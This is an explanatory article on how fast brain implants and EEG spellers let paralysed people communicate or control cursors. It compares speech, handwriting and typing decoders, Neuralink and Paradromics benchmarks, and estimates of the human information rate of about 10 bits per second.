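Speech signals also persist in the brain long after a person loses the ability to speak. Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, decoded sentences from a woman who had lost her speech in a brainstem stroke more than 18 years earlier. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from T17, a man with ALS who could move only his eyes. His speech motor cortex responded more strongly when he attempted to say a word than when he imagined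 saying it, although the two would have looked the same to an observer.

### From spikes to a sentence

T15, a man with ALS whose speech only expert listeners could follow, uses the most thoroughly tested speech decoder. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns his attempts to speak into text.

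T15 has four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. As in the BrainGate cursor experiments, software reduces each electrode's signal to two numbers, the count of spikes from nearby neurons and the signal's power in the frequency range of those spikes. The decoder therefore receives 512 numbers from the 256 electrodes every 20 milliseconds.

A neural network uses these numbers to estimate which phoneme, or speech sound, T15 is trying to make. Every 80 milliseconds, it assigns a probability to each of the 39 phonemes of American English, to silence and to a "blank", which means no new sound has begun.

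Training this network is difficult because the researchers know which sentence T15 was trying to say but not exactly when he attempted each sound. They use connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities the network assigns to every possible timing of the sentence's phonemes. Training adjusts the network to maximize this total, which doesn't require knowing the true timing.

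Next, a language model searches a 125,000-word vocabulary for likely word sequences that fit the phonemes. This step would be necessary even if the network never made a mistake, because "ice cream" and "I scream" contain the same phonemes and only context can distinguish them.

Words appear on the screen while T15 is still speaking. When he stops, the system decodes the whole sentence again and a large language model rescores the leading candidates. With the newest decoder, this final step took a median of 1.8 seconds, or 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. The supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that the model is also given his recent sentences, which help it choose words that suit the conversation. The system can then read the sentence aloud in a synthetic copy of his former voice.

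Handwriting decoders follow the same steps with letters in place of phonemes. T5's decoder estimated the probability of each character and the probability that he had just started a new one. Each letter appeared on screen 0.4 to 0.7 seconds after he finished it.

### The language model's share of the work

T5's results show the effect of a language model clearly because he saw the decoder's raw output and the researchers applied the model afterwards. In the raw output, 5.9 percent of characters and 25.1 percent of words were wrong, since one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. The language model reduced the errors to 0.89 percent of characters and 3.4 percent of words.

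It also introduced mistakes. Its 50,000-word vocabulary did not include "epidural" or "sailfish", so it changed them to "epidermal" and "salt fish".

Metzger and colleagues compared their speech decoder with and without its language model and vocabulary limits. The neural network alone got 29.4 percent of phonemes wrong, and the full system got 18.5 percent wrong. The network therefore decoded most phonemes correctly from the brain signal alone. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a language model can more easily override the neural evidence when a decoder predicts words or meanings directly than when it predicts letters or phonemes.

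### Attempted handwriting

In the main test, T5 copied sentences from a screen at his own pace, writing each letter on top of the last. He drew a tilde for a full stop and a greater-than sign for a space because the decoder could detect those symbols more easily. Over five days, his speed levelled off at 90 characters, or 18 words, per minute. He had no backspace, so he kept writing when the decoder made a mistake. When he answered open-ended questions, he wrote 73.8 characters per minute, with 8.5 percent of characters wrong before any correction.

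By the last day, the decoder had trained on 572 sentences, or 7.3 hours of recordings, which is very little for a neural network. Willett and colleagues made more training data by cutting the recordings into individual letters and rearranging them into artificial sentences.

T5 wrote more than twice as fast as the best participant had typed with an implanted cursor. Willett and colleagues think letters are easier to tell apart than the straight movements a cursor requires. Two straight strokes at slightly different angles produce similar neural activity throughout. An "a" and a "d" both begin with a counter-clockwise curl, but the decoder can distinguish them by the pen movements that follow.

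To test this idea, Willett and colleagues compared T5's neural activity for 16 letters and 16 straight lines. The distance between each pattern and the one most like it was 72 percent larger for letters than for lines. The letter patterns varied only slightly more across electrodes than the line patterns, but far more over time. The researchers also designed an artificial alphabet with fewer similar shapes, which should in theory be easier to decode than the Latin alphabet.

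### Attempted typing

A later BrainGate decoder, described by Justin Jude and colleagues in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), uses attempted finger movements. The participant looks at a picture of a QWERTY keyboard and tries to extend, flex or curl one of ten fingers. Each of these 30 movements corresponds to a key. A language model corrects the text using the preceding few words.

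Two people with paralysed limbs tested the typing device. The faster one, T18, has a spinal cord injury and can still speak. At his fastest, he typed 22 words (110 characters) per minute, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. The second participant, who has advanced ALS, typed 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* reports that both typed at home and needed as few as 30 sentences of calibration.

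T18's best speed was 22 words per minute, which Nature Asia reports as 81 percent of an able-bodied phone typist's speed. The comparison must be with a fairly slow group, since 22 is only 61 percent of the 36 words per minute that Palin and colleagues measured for phone users in general.

T18's speed came partly from practice. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, analysed seven of his sessions, with recordings from 384 electrodes on both sides of the brain. His average speed rose from 34 to 91 characters per minute, while the decoder's design stayed the same and its raw error rate remained around 10 percent of characters. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that T18 was learning a motor skill, even though his fingers didn't move. His average in the best session is a better guide to what he could sustain than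 his peak of 110 characters per minute.

Finger typing has some advantages over speech decoding. A person can type privately around other people, and T18's text contained few errors. Edward Chang, whose laboratory built the speech system that Metzger and colleagues describe, says in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* that researchers don't yet know which approach is better. He thinks brain signals for hand movement are easier to decode, but those for speech may be faster and more direct.

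### Attempted speech

Two speech decoders appeared in the same issue of *Nature* in 2023. Francis Willett, who had led the handwriting study, and colleagues built one of them for T12, a woman in her sixties with ALS. She had four 64-electrode arrays, two in the speech motor cortex and two in Broca's area, a nearby language region. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implanted devices, gives her speed as 62 words per minute. The word error rate was 23.8 percent with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 9.1 percent with a vocabulary of 50.

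Metzger and colleagues developed the other for a 47-year-old woman, using a sheet of 253 ECoG electrodes on the surface of her brain. She silently attempted to say sentences from a 1,024-word vocabulary, moving her mouth as well as she could. On 249 sentences not used in training, her median speed was 78 words per minute and the median word error rate was 25.5 percent. Her usual device, which tracked her head movements, allowed about 14 words per minute.

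The decoder got about 45 percent of her sentences exactly right. Some of the errors in the rest were harmless, such as "Did you know him well" for "Did you know him very well". Others changed the meaning, as when "Is she a friend of yours" became "I see afraid of yours".

When the researchers reran the decoder on the same recordings with a larger vocabulary of 39,378 words, the error rate rose only to 27.6 percent. However, the sentences still used the original 1,024 words, so this simulation did not test how well she could say the additional ones.

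The system was faster still with a fixed set of 50 useful phrases, which the researchers decoded from recordings at 101 words per minute with 4.9 percent of words wrong. That speed overstates how much she could communicate, because choosing one phrase out of 50 conveys at most 5.6 bits. If the phrases averaged five words, 101 words per minute would be about 20 phrases per minute, or less than 2 bits per second. The usual conversion of one bit per character would give 8.4 bits per second, because it assumes that she could have said anything.

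In T15's first results, published in 2024, decoding was slower but much more accurate. Over more than eight months, the decoder correctly decoded 97.5 percent of his words with the 125,000-word vocabulary, and he conversed at about 32 words per minute.

### Two years of speech decoding at home

For the first nine months, a researcher had to be present whenever T15 used the system. The trial's rules then changed to let his carers connect the equipment, which takes them about 20 minutes. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days, sometimes for 19 hours at a stretch, and kept a full-time job. Without it, he could communicate at 6.8 words per minute through an expert interpreter, or at 6.3 with a mouse controlled by head movements.

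By the end of the period Card and colleagues analysed, nearly two years after surgery, T15 had communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. These sentences contained almost two million words, which would take about 580 hours to produce at that speed. The system had been on for 3,800 hours, so he was producing text roughly 15 percent of the time. The rest of the time, he was controlling his computer, correcting or rating sentences, or not using the system.

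Only T15 knew what he had meant to say in these conversations, so nobody could check their accuracy independently. He rated 53 percent of sentences as entirely correct and corrected another 13 percent. A further 26 percent were mostly correct, meaning at least about two-thirds of the words were right, and 8 percent were wrong.

A cautious estimate from these ratings is that about 82 percent of his words came out correctly, or 46 per minute. This assumes that the "mostly correct" sentences were only two-thirds right and that the wrong ones contained no correct words. In the sentences he went on to fix, about one word in eight was wrong before he corrected anything. The true figure is probably higher, because T15 estimated in answers published in the study's supplement that most of the longer "mostly correct" sentences were 85 to 95 percent right. He also noticed that the decoder did worse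 on sentences of three words or fewer, which give the language model little context.

At first, T15 tried to speak aloud. He later switched to moving his face without making a sound, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. To measure the effect on accuracy, Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences from a screen. With voiced speech, he averaged 30.6 words per minute and the decoder got more than 99 percent of words right. With silent speech, he averaged 49.7 words per minute and accuracy was 96.5 percent. His everyday sentences averaged about 11 words, so the decoder would make an error roughly every three sentences with silent speech and every nine or more with voiced speech.

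The faster method is clearly better for casual conversation, since it conveys about 48 correct words per minute instead of 30. The slower one may be worth the time for a contract or a message to a doctor.

### Inner speech

Attempted speech is slow and tiring for people with weak muscles and poor breath control. Kunz and colleagues therefore tested whether a decoder could use inner speech, in which a person imagines saying a sentence without trying to move.

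The researchers first recorded brain activity in four people as they attempted to say, imagined, heard and read seven short words. In parts of the speech motor cortex, each word produced similar patterns in all these conditions, but the patterns were weaker when the person was not attempting to speak. This explains why a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some inner speech.

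Three participants then imagined saying set sentences while a decoder produced text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14 percent for T15, 24 percent for T12 and 33 percent for T16, a woman who had had a brainstem stroke. T15 and T16 also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent. All three participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked more natural to other people, but decoding it is still much less accurate than decoding T15's attempted speech.

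Decoding inner speech also raises a privacy problem. When T15 and T16 silently counted shapes on a screen, a decoder restricted to number words picked up a rising count, although nobody had told them to count in words. Text decoded from freer thought was mostly gibberish. The researchers tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined sentences as silence, which was possible because neural activity differs consistently between attempted and imagined speech. They also had T12 switch on an inner-speech decoder by imagining a keyword, and the system correctly identified whether the keyword was present in 98.75 percent of trials.

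### Text output compared

The table gives correct words per minute, which is speed multiplied by the share of words that were right. The last column converts this to text bits at five characters per word and one bit per character. The table omits inner speech because its results are mainly error rates.

| Channel | Words per minute | Word error rate | Correct words per minute | Text bits per second |
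|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best EEG speller, cued targets | – | – | 14 | 1.2 |
| EEG speller, set phrase without cues | – | – | 8 | 0.7 |
| Handwriting, T5, live output | 18 | 25.1% | 13 | 1.1 |
| Handwriting, T5, corrected afterwards | 18 | 3.4% | 17 | 1.4 |
| Finger typing, T18, peak | 22 | 1.6% | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech, T12 | 62 | 23.8% | 47 | 3.9 |
| Speech, ECoG, 1,024 words | 78 | 25.5% | 58 | 4.8 |
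| Speech, T15, first results | 32 | 2.5% | 31 | 2.6 |
| Speech, T15, copying aloud | 31 | Under 1% | 30 | 2.5 |
| Speech, T15, copying silently | 50 | 3.5% | 48 | 4.0 |
| Speech, T15, everyday use | 56 | Self-rated | About 46 | About 3.8 |
| Natural speech | 160 | – | 160 | 13 |

The EEG figures already account for the time spent deleting wrong letters. The implant figures only exclude the wrong words, so they overstate the bandwidth of systems with high error rates, because a listener still has to work out which words are wrong or the user has to fix them. The ECoG system's figure for text bits is also slightly too high, because text limited to a 1,024-word vocabulary is more predictable than ordinary English.

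*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists the ECoG system's 78 words per minute as the record. T15's 2026 results were slower but far more accurate, and they are the only results in the table that include a long period of everyday conversation.

### Why spellers can have higher bit rates and produce less text

T5's handwriting decoder produces more text per minute than the record EEG speller but has a lower information transfer rate. It chose among 31 characters at 90 per minute, with about 5.4 percent errors. If each error counts as a wrong choice, the standard formula gives 395 bits per minute, compared with the speller's 473. Correct selections minus wrong ones come to 80 characters per minute, or 16 words, for T5 and 69 per minute for the speller. The speller's information transfer rate is higher only because it has a larger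 menu, of 80 to 160 targets.

The difference in text output is larger when no cue marks the next target. T5 produced about 61 net characters per minute while answering questions in his own words. The EEG users in the uncued test produced about 42, although they were entering a phrase they had been given.

Someone using an EEG speller has to find each letter on the screen, look at it and wait for the flicker to finish. T5, the participant in the handwriting study, already knew how to write every letter and could begin the next one as soon as he finished the last, without looking at a keyboard. Attempted speech saves more time, since a speaker can produce a whole word in the time it takes to select one or two letters with an EEG speller.

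Handwriting and speech decoders also benefit more from language models than the record spellers did. They can track several possible versions of a sentence and use later words to correct earlier ones. A speller could do the same when its user writes ordinary text, but the record tests used isolated targets, which no language model can predict.

For speech, the ITR depends heavily on what counts as a choice. If each of T12's words is a choice from the 50-word vocabulary, 62 words per minute with 9.1 percent errors gives 291 bits per minute, well below the EEG record. With the 125,000-word vocabulary and 23.8 percent errors, the same speed gives 751 bits per minute. The larger vocabulary lets T12 say far more, but the formula assigns a rare technical term the same probability as "the", so neither score is a good measure of the information in her sentences.

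### What still limits implanted decoders

All the implant results in the table come from five people, and performance varies between users. The second finger typist was less than half as fast as T18. T5 was the best of three participants in an earlier cursor study, so a typical user might write more slowly than he did.

Every user needs brain surgery, and the BrainGate participants also have connectors that pass through the skin. T15's electrodes connect by cable to a cart of computers, so he cannot take the system outside his home. Wireless implants would remove the cable but would need to transmit enough data for speech decoding.

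Neural recordings also change from day to day. Daniel Rubin, who helped develop the typing decoder, compares it in Scientific American to a musical instrument that needs daily tuning. Other systems need less tuning. T15's decoder updates itself during use, and he starts the day with at most 20 calibration sentences. In a separate test of the ECoG system, the researchers stopped retraining a decoder that recognizes 26 code words, and it remained 96.8 percent accurate over the next 19 sessions.

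Even the fastest participants attempted speech at only half the normal speed, partly because people with paralysis often struggle with breathing and weak muscles when they try to talk. T15 sped up by two-thirds with the same electrodes when he stopped using his voice. Inner speech might allow higher speeds by avoiding movement altogether, but its decoders would first have to become much more accurate.

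## Implanted cursor control and claims about device capacity

In 2026, a Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second, the highest score yet for moving a cursor with a brain implant. Paradromics, which is developing a rival implant, reports more than 200 bits per second for its device. Neuralink's score is based on a person's clicks on targets, so it measures intended output. Paradromics played tones to sheep and tested how well a decoder could identify the tones from brain recordings, so its figure measures the device's capacity.

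### Neuralink's scores from 2024 to 2026

Neuralink's test is Webgrid, the grid game scored by achieved bitrate. One square lights up, and the participant moves the cursor there and clicks.

The three BrainGate participants who took an earlier version of the test in 2017 scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink user, scored 4.6 in his first research session in 2024. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows his daily best rising to about 8, then falling to about 2 as some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain. The score returned to about 8 after Neuralink's engineers made the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved the decoder and changed the user interface.

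Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that nine or ten of the 64 threads remained in place. ElonX reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second in June 2024 with about 15 percent of his electrodes active, or about 150. T5 had 192 electrodes in the BrainGate cursor experiments, yet Arbaugh's score was more than twice T5's. Some of the difference comes from the size of the grid, but the number of working electrodes was not the main limit on Arbaugh's early scores.

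The second participant, Alex Conley, moved a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant and passed the pre-Neuralink record for cursor control on the first day, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update — Second Participant*. His surgeons reduced the brain's movement and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface, and his threads stayed in place.

Results vary a good deal between people. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* lists best scores from 4.93 to 10.39 for six participants up to January 2026. Nick Wray, who held the record of 10.39, passed 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so a high score does not always take months of practice.

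### Pretraining on 50,000 hours of recordings

The current record came with Neuralink's October 2026 announcement about decoders, which Łysoń (2026) describes in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. In a little over two years, the company had collected more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its participants. Most of these recordings were of little use for training ordinary decoders, because that training requires data on what the person was trying to do at each moment.

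Neuralink used these recordings to train encoders, neural networks that learn recurring patterns without labels. A common way to train one is to hide parts of a recording and have the network predict the missing parts. The encoder turns noisy, drifting signals into a more stable description of the brain's activity, and a decoder learns to convert that description into cursor movements.

The main benefit was less calibration. Participants had spent an average of 55 minutes a week on it, usually about ten minutes a day, but some now need only ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after calibration.

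The new decoders also helped with speed. Six participants set personal records, and three of them beat 10.39 bits per second, including P15, who reached 11.32. Neuralink also demonstrated a decoder that identifies which object the person wants and makes the cursor jump to it, so the person doesn't have to steer the cursor across the screen.

Neuralink wants to combine recordings from many people into one general model of the motor cortex, which could spare new users much of the calibration. Łysoń reports that models trained on several people's data have so far not improved live control. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, however, describes an academic project in which pretraining a network on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people improved decoding on eight tasks. But the pretrained network's advantage over one trained from scratch disappeared once a task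 had more than about an hour and a half of its own data. Neuralink's participants use their implants for hours a day, so they may have less to gain from other people's recordings than a new user would.

### From bits to clicks

Each net correct click on Webgrid's public 30-by-30 grid counts as 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits per second equals 1.15 net correct clicks per second, or 69 per minute. The table converts the other scores in the same way, using a 35-by-35 grid for the Neuralink employee's record, as reported by ElonX, and a six-by-six grid for BrainGate. The remaining click rates are calculated assuming the public grid, and would be about 4 percent lower if the grid was 35 by 35.

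| Person | Bits per second | Net correct clicks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| T5, BrainGate, 2017 | 3.7 | 43 |
| Arbaugh, first session, 2024 | 4.6 | 28 |
| Arbaugh, June 2024 | 9.51 | 58 |
| Wray | 10.39 | 64 |
| P15, 2026 | 11.32 | 69 |
| Neuralink engineers with a mouse | About 10 | About 61 |
| Best Neuralink employee | 17.1 | 100 |

If Arbaugh's first session used the public grid, each of his clicks counted for almost twice as many bits as T5's, so he set a record despite clicking less often. His squares would also have been much smaller relative to the grid, so his higher score would partly reflect more precise cursor control.

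P15's rate of 69 clicks per minute happens to equal the net selection rate of the fastest EEG speller in its cued test. The speller's bit rate was lower, at 7.9 bits per second, because it had 80 to 160 targets instead of 900. If each selection entered one letter, both would type about 14 words per minute.

A cursor user could probably go faster than that on an on-screen keyboard, where the keys are larger and closer together than Webgrid's squares. A random square on a 30-by-30 grid is on average about 16 squares away, so by Fitts's formula the movement has a difficulty of about 4 bits. At 1.15 clicks per second, P15's throughput would be about 4.6 bits per second. If the next key were typically three key-widths away, the difficulty would be 2 bits, and the same throughput would allow 2.3 letters per second, or 28 words per minute. This estimate is optimistic because it allows no time for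 finding the key or composing.

Neuralink users can write faster by imagining finger movements on a digital keyboard. Tesla North reports that participants with ALS have reached 40 words per minute this way, almost twice T18's best speed with the BrainGate typing decoder. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute in its speech trial.

### Are the best users faster than a mouse?

Neuralink says that 11.32 bits per second is better than most able-bodied people can do. This is plausible, since the company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse, and P15's estimated throughput of 4.6 bits per second is within the 4 to 5 that mouse users typically achieve in other on-screen tests.

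But P15's score is a personal best, and the highest among about 30 participants. The comparable score for able-bodied users would be about 50 percent higher, at the 17.1 that ElonX attributes to Bliss Chapman, a former Neuralink employee. Typical mouse users would probably outscore typical implant users too. The six participants in ElonX's list have a median best score of about 8.3, and their everyday scores must be lower.

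Practice affects the comparison in both directions. Most people have used a mouse for years but have never played Webgrid. Arbaugh played it every day and spent up to eight hours on weekdays in research sessions. Neuralink's engineers are a better comparison group than the general public because they know the game, but they are a small and hardly random sample.

Webgrid also leaves out much of what people do with a mouse. The lit square shows the player where to go, whereas someone using a web page has to read it and decide what to click. Drawing a line or dragging a window requires control over the whole path, which the score does not measure.

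The jumping cursor would make the comparison harder to interpret, although Łysoń describes it separately from the record, so the 11.32 may not have depended on it. If a decoder can infer the target directly, it removes the travel time across the screen, which is the main reason small, distant targets are slow to reach. Mouse users still have to move the pointer all the way, so a fair comparison would have to give them similar help, such as software that predicts the target from the start of a hand movement.

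Webgrid's targets are random, so software can't guess them from context as it can in ordinary computer use. If an email has just arrived, for example, the "reply" button is a likely target, and a decoder that took this into account would need less information from the brain. The user would save time, but as with a language model, the bit rate would then include information that the user had not supplied.

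None of these adjustments changes the order of magnitude. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Elon Musk forecasts scores of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second. Even 100 bits per second would take ten correct clicks per second on the public grid.

### Playing tones to sheep

Paradromics calls its benchmark SONIC, short for "standard for optimizing neural interface capacity". The company's implant, Connexus, records from about 420 electrodes 1.5 millimetres deep in the cortex and sends the data wirelessly. For the benchmark, surgeons placed the implant in the auditory cortex of sheep, where neurons respond quickly to sound and different neurons respond best to different frequencies.

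*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) describes playing sheep a rapid sequence of pure tones through a loudspeaker, each lasting about 10 milliseconds. The researchers chose the frequencies separately for each sheep to suit the neurons near its implant. For each tone, a small neural network took the spike counts and spike-band power from every electrode between 10 and 60 milliseconds after the tone began and estimated which tone had been played. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the tones played and the network's estimates.

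Two sheep averaged 202 and 230 bits per second. If the tones had no gaps between them, there were about 100 per second, so 200 bits per second is about 2 bits per tone. Telling four equally likely tones apart without error gives the same amount of information.

The result shows that the implant can record detailed, fast-changing activity with little enough noise for a decoder to use, and that the system can do this quickly. The processing delay was 56 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the rest of the brain's response to the tone. The sheep's own hearing added about 20 milliseconds, which the benchmark does not count. *SONIC*, the full account of the benchmark, reports that the rate was still above 100 bits per second with a total delay of 11 milliseconds.

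The evidence on stability is more limited. The recordings were made nine to ten months after surgery, so the implants had lasted through the early period in which tissue heals around the electrodes, but people may need an implant to last for decades. Older devices have a much longer record. Most of the Utah arrays in 14 people continued to pick up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*).

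Perkins and colleagues also left out randomly chosen electrodes and recalculated the rate. The rate increased with the number of electrodes and was still rising when all of them were in use, so more electrodes would have helped. Paradromics expects added electrodes to keep raising the rate until they are about 100 micrometres apart, a third of the present spacing, when neighbouring electrodes would start to record much the same signal.

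### Why 200 bits per second is not a communication speed

A computer, not the sheep, chose the tones, and the implant recovered part of what the computer sent. To communicate at that rate, a person would have to make the equivalent of 100 four-way choices every second.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes a demonstration in which text streams across a screen at a skilled reader's pace. The researchers assigned each character a sequence of five tones, played the sequences to a sheep and turned the decoded tones back into letters. With 10-millisecond tones, that would be 20 characters per second, or 240 words per minute. This illustrates the implant's capacity, but the researchers supplied the text.

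The company says its rates are 10 to 20 times higher than those BrainGate and Neuralink achieved in clinical trials. Those trials measured people clicking on targets, so the ratio compares a recording device alone with a device and its user. To compare the implants themselves, researchers would have to run SONIC with a Utah array or a Neuralink N1 in the same part of the brain.

EEG is a closer comparison, because visual spellers also detect a signal from outside the person. The Paradromics rate is only three to four times the 61 bits per second that Ming and colleagues obtained from EEG responses to flicker. That figure leaves out the time spent on eye movements, and including it cut the EEG rate to about 4.5 bits per second. The comparison is rough, since the EEG experiment tested vision in people and the Paradromics experiment tested hearing in sheep, but the EEG result shows how much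 a rate can fall when someone has to choose each target.

Paradromics also compares its rate with about 40 bits per second for transcribed speech and concludes that its implant has capacity to spare. The benchmark alone does not support that conclusion, because the 200 bits per second were information about tones. The motor cortex may carry much less information about the words someone is trying to say, or carry it in a form that is harder to record. The company cautions that performance in SONIC will not transfer directly to other applications.

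### The case for a benchmark without a user

Paradromics tests this way because clinical trials are slow and expensive, and each covers only a particular use. A company that could compare designs only by implanting them in people would need years to learn whether a different electrode spacing was better. *Think Fast* cites the semiconductor industry, where engineers run standard tests on new chips before anyone builds a product with them. Such tests reveal problems earlier, though they don't replace trials with users.

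Leaving out the user helps when measuring a device's capacity, because two implants of very different quality could get the same score if a person's choices were the slowest part of the system. Playing tones faster than any animal could act on them ensures that the implant and its decoder limit the score.

The company's planned trial in people with severely impaired speech would test communication more directly. Its primary endpoint is safety, and speech performance is one of the secondary endpoints.

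### Uses for spare capacity

An implant that can carry information much faster than its user can deliberately produce it may still be better than one that only just keeps up, partly because it can shorten the delay. Choosing one of 32 commands takes 5 bits. An ideal decoder could collect them in 25 milliseconds at 200 bits per second, but would need 500 milliseconds at 10 bits per second. A user giving one command per second would produce 5 bits per second with either device, but each command would arrive 500 milliseconds late with the slower one. In Paradromics' demonstration with a Super Mario game, a 200-millisecond delay made play clumsy and a 500-millisecond delay made it impossible.

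Spare capacity can also reduce errors. In the text demonstration, five tones at about 2 bits each carried roughly 10 bits, about twice what it takes to pick one of 40 characters. The decoder could therefore misidentify a tone and still find the right character, and accuracy was close to perfect. A speech or cursor decoder can similarly reduce errors by combining signals from many electrodes, as long as each carries at least a little information about the same intention.

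More channels might also let someone control several things at once. Conley used to play shooting games with a mouth-operated joystick, which could move his character or aim, but not both at the same time. He now moves with the joystick and aims with the implant. Neuralink is working on decoding several intended movements at once, which would let the implant do both.

Finally, extra electrodes serve as spares if some are damaged. Arbaugh lost the use of about 85 percent of his electrodes and later doubled his first score. A 96-electrode array that lost the same share would have about 14 left.

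## Whether the limit lies in the interface or in the person

An implant can pick up more than 200 bits per second about tones played to a sheep, but the best human user of an implanted cursor has reached only 11.32 bits per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argue that better implants won't raise the human rate much, because people choose what to do at only about 10 bits per second. Their evidence is strong for deliberate choices, such as which word to say next, but weaker for the control of movement, and it doesn't cover signals that people give off unintentionally.

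### Perception without movement

Zheng and Meister measure a person's information rate by how many different outcomes the person could have produced in a given time. Only differences that matter to the task count, so a typist who hits the right key a little harder conveys no extra information. When the outcomes are equally likely, the calculation is the same as for a speller that never makes mistakes.

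Typing and the arm movements Fitts studied both gave about 10 bits per second at best, but slow muscles could explain that limit. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for contests in which people take in information before they have to act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. When Tommy Cherry set a world record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

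Memory contests allow similar calculations. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in any of 52! orders, or about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record holder memorized a deck in 12.74 seconds. In another event, contestants memorize as many random binary digits as they can in five minutes.

| Contest | Information, bits | Time spent looking | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded Rubik's cube | 65 | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
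| Deck of cards | 226 | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Binary digits | 1,467 | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Cherry took only slightly longer to solve the cube than to study it. Zheng and Meister argue that if hands were much slower than perception, blindfolded solvers would spend most of their time turning the cube. Meister answers the objection about slow fingers the same way in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, arguing that information also enters the brain at about 10 bits per second, so the fingers do not limit the rate much.

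However, these contests test memory as well as perception. Zheng and Meister point out that the card contestants had to remember the deck for five minutes and still took in information as fast as the cube solver, so holding information for longer doesn't lower the rate, but storing it might. People seem to be faster when they have little to store. In a 1956 experiment that Zheng and Meister cite, 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among about 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so naming two drawings from a half-second view works out to 40 bits per second. That may be too high, since people could keep identifying the drawings after they disappeared.

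### How constant is the rate?

The estimates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister consider this spread small because the gap they want to explain is far larger. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, 100 million times more than people act on. For an interface designer, though, the spread is large, because at one bit per character it runs from 60 to 600 words per minute.

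Some of the spread comes from differences in how researchers count information. The survey lists speech at 39 bits per second, an estimate by Coupé and colleagues that largely ignores context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from up to 128 preceding tokens in a large set of recorded English conversations. In uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, people conveyed about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5 bits per second across stretches.

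The video game figures are less reliable. Zheng and Meister count up to 36 ways to place a T-shaped piece in Tetris, and the best players place three or four pieces per second. If every placement were equally likely, each would carry log₂36, or 5.2 bits, and players would produce 16 to 21 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give about 7, apparently because they multiplied the number of placements by the speed before taking the logarithm. The higher range is an upper limit, because a good player rarely has 36 sensible options. For the strategy game StarCraft, they assume that each action carries one bit, like a letter of English, so that estimate is not independent evidence of a common rate.

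Simple reactions convey fewer bits per second. In experiments from the 1950s, people pressed the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and their reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. The rate was about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the options added about a fifth of a second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated from the drop in accuracy that people can select and prioritize information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

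The rate also depends on the difficulty of the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of people's tracking movements from their corrections of unexpected errors, and found that the corrections carried more information when the task was harder. A rate measured on an easy task may therefore underestimate what a person can do.

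The survey's output tasks range from roughly 5 to 20 bits per second, with speech at 13 and Tetris at no more than about 20. "About 10" is a reasonable summary, but the rate varies by task. Zheng and Meister mention a 1970 report of a much higher rate, in a person who seemed to remember images of 10,000 random dots after seeing each image for two minutes. That would be about 80 bits per second, but no one has published a confirmation.

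### The telephone prediction

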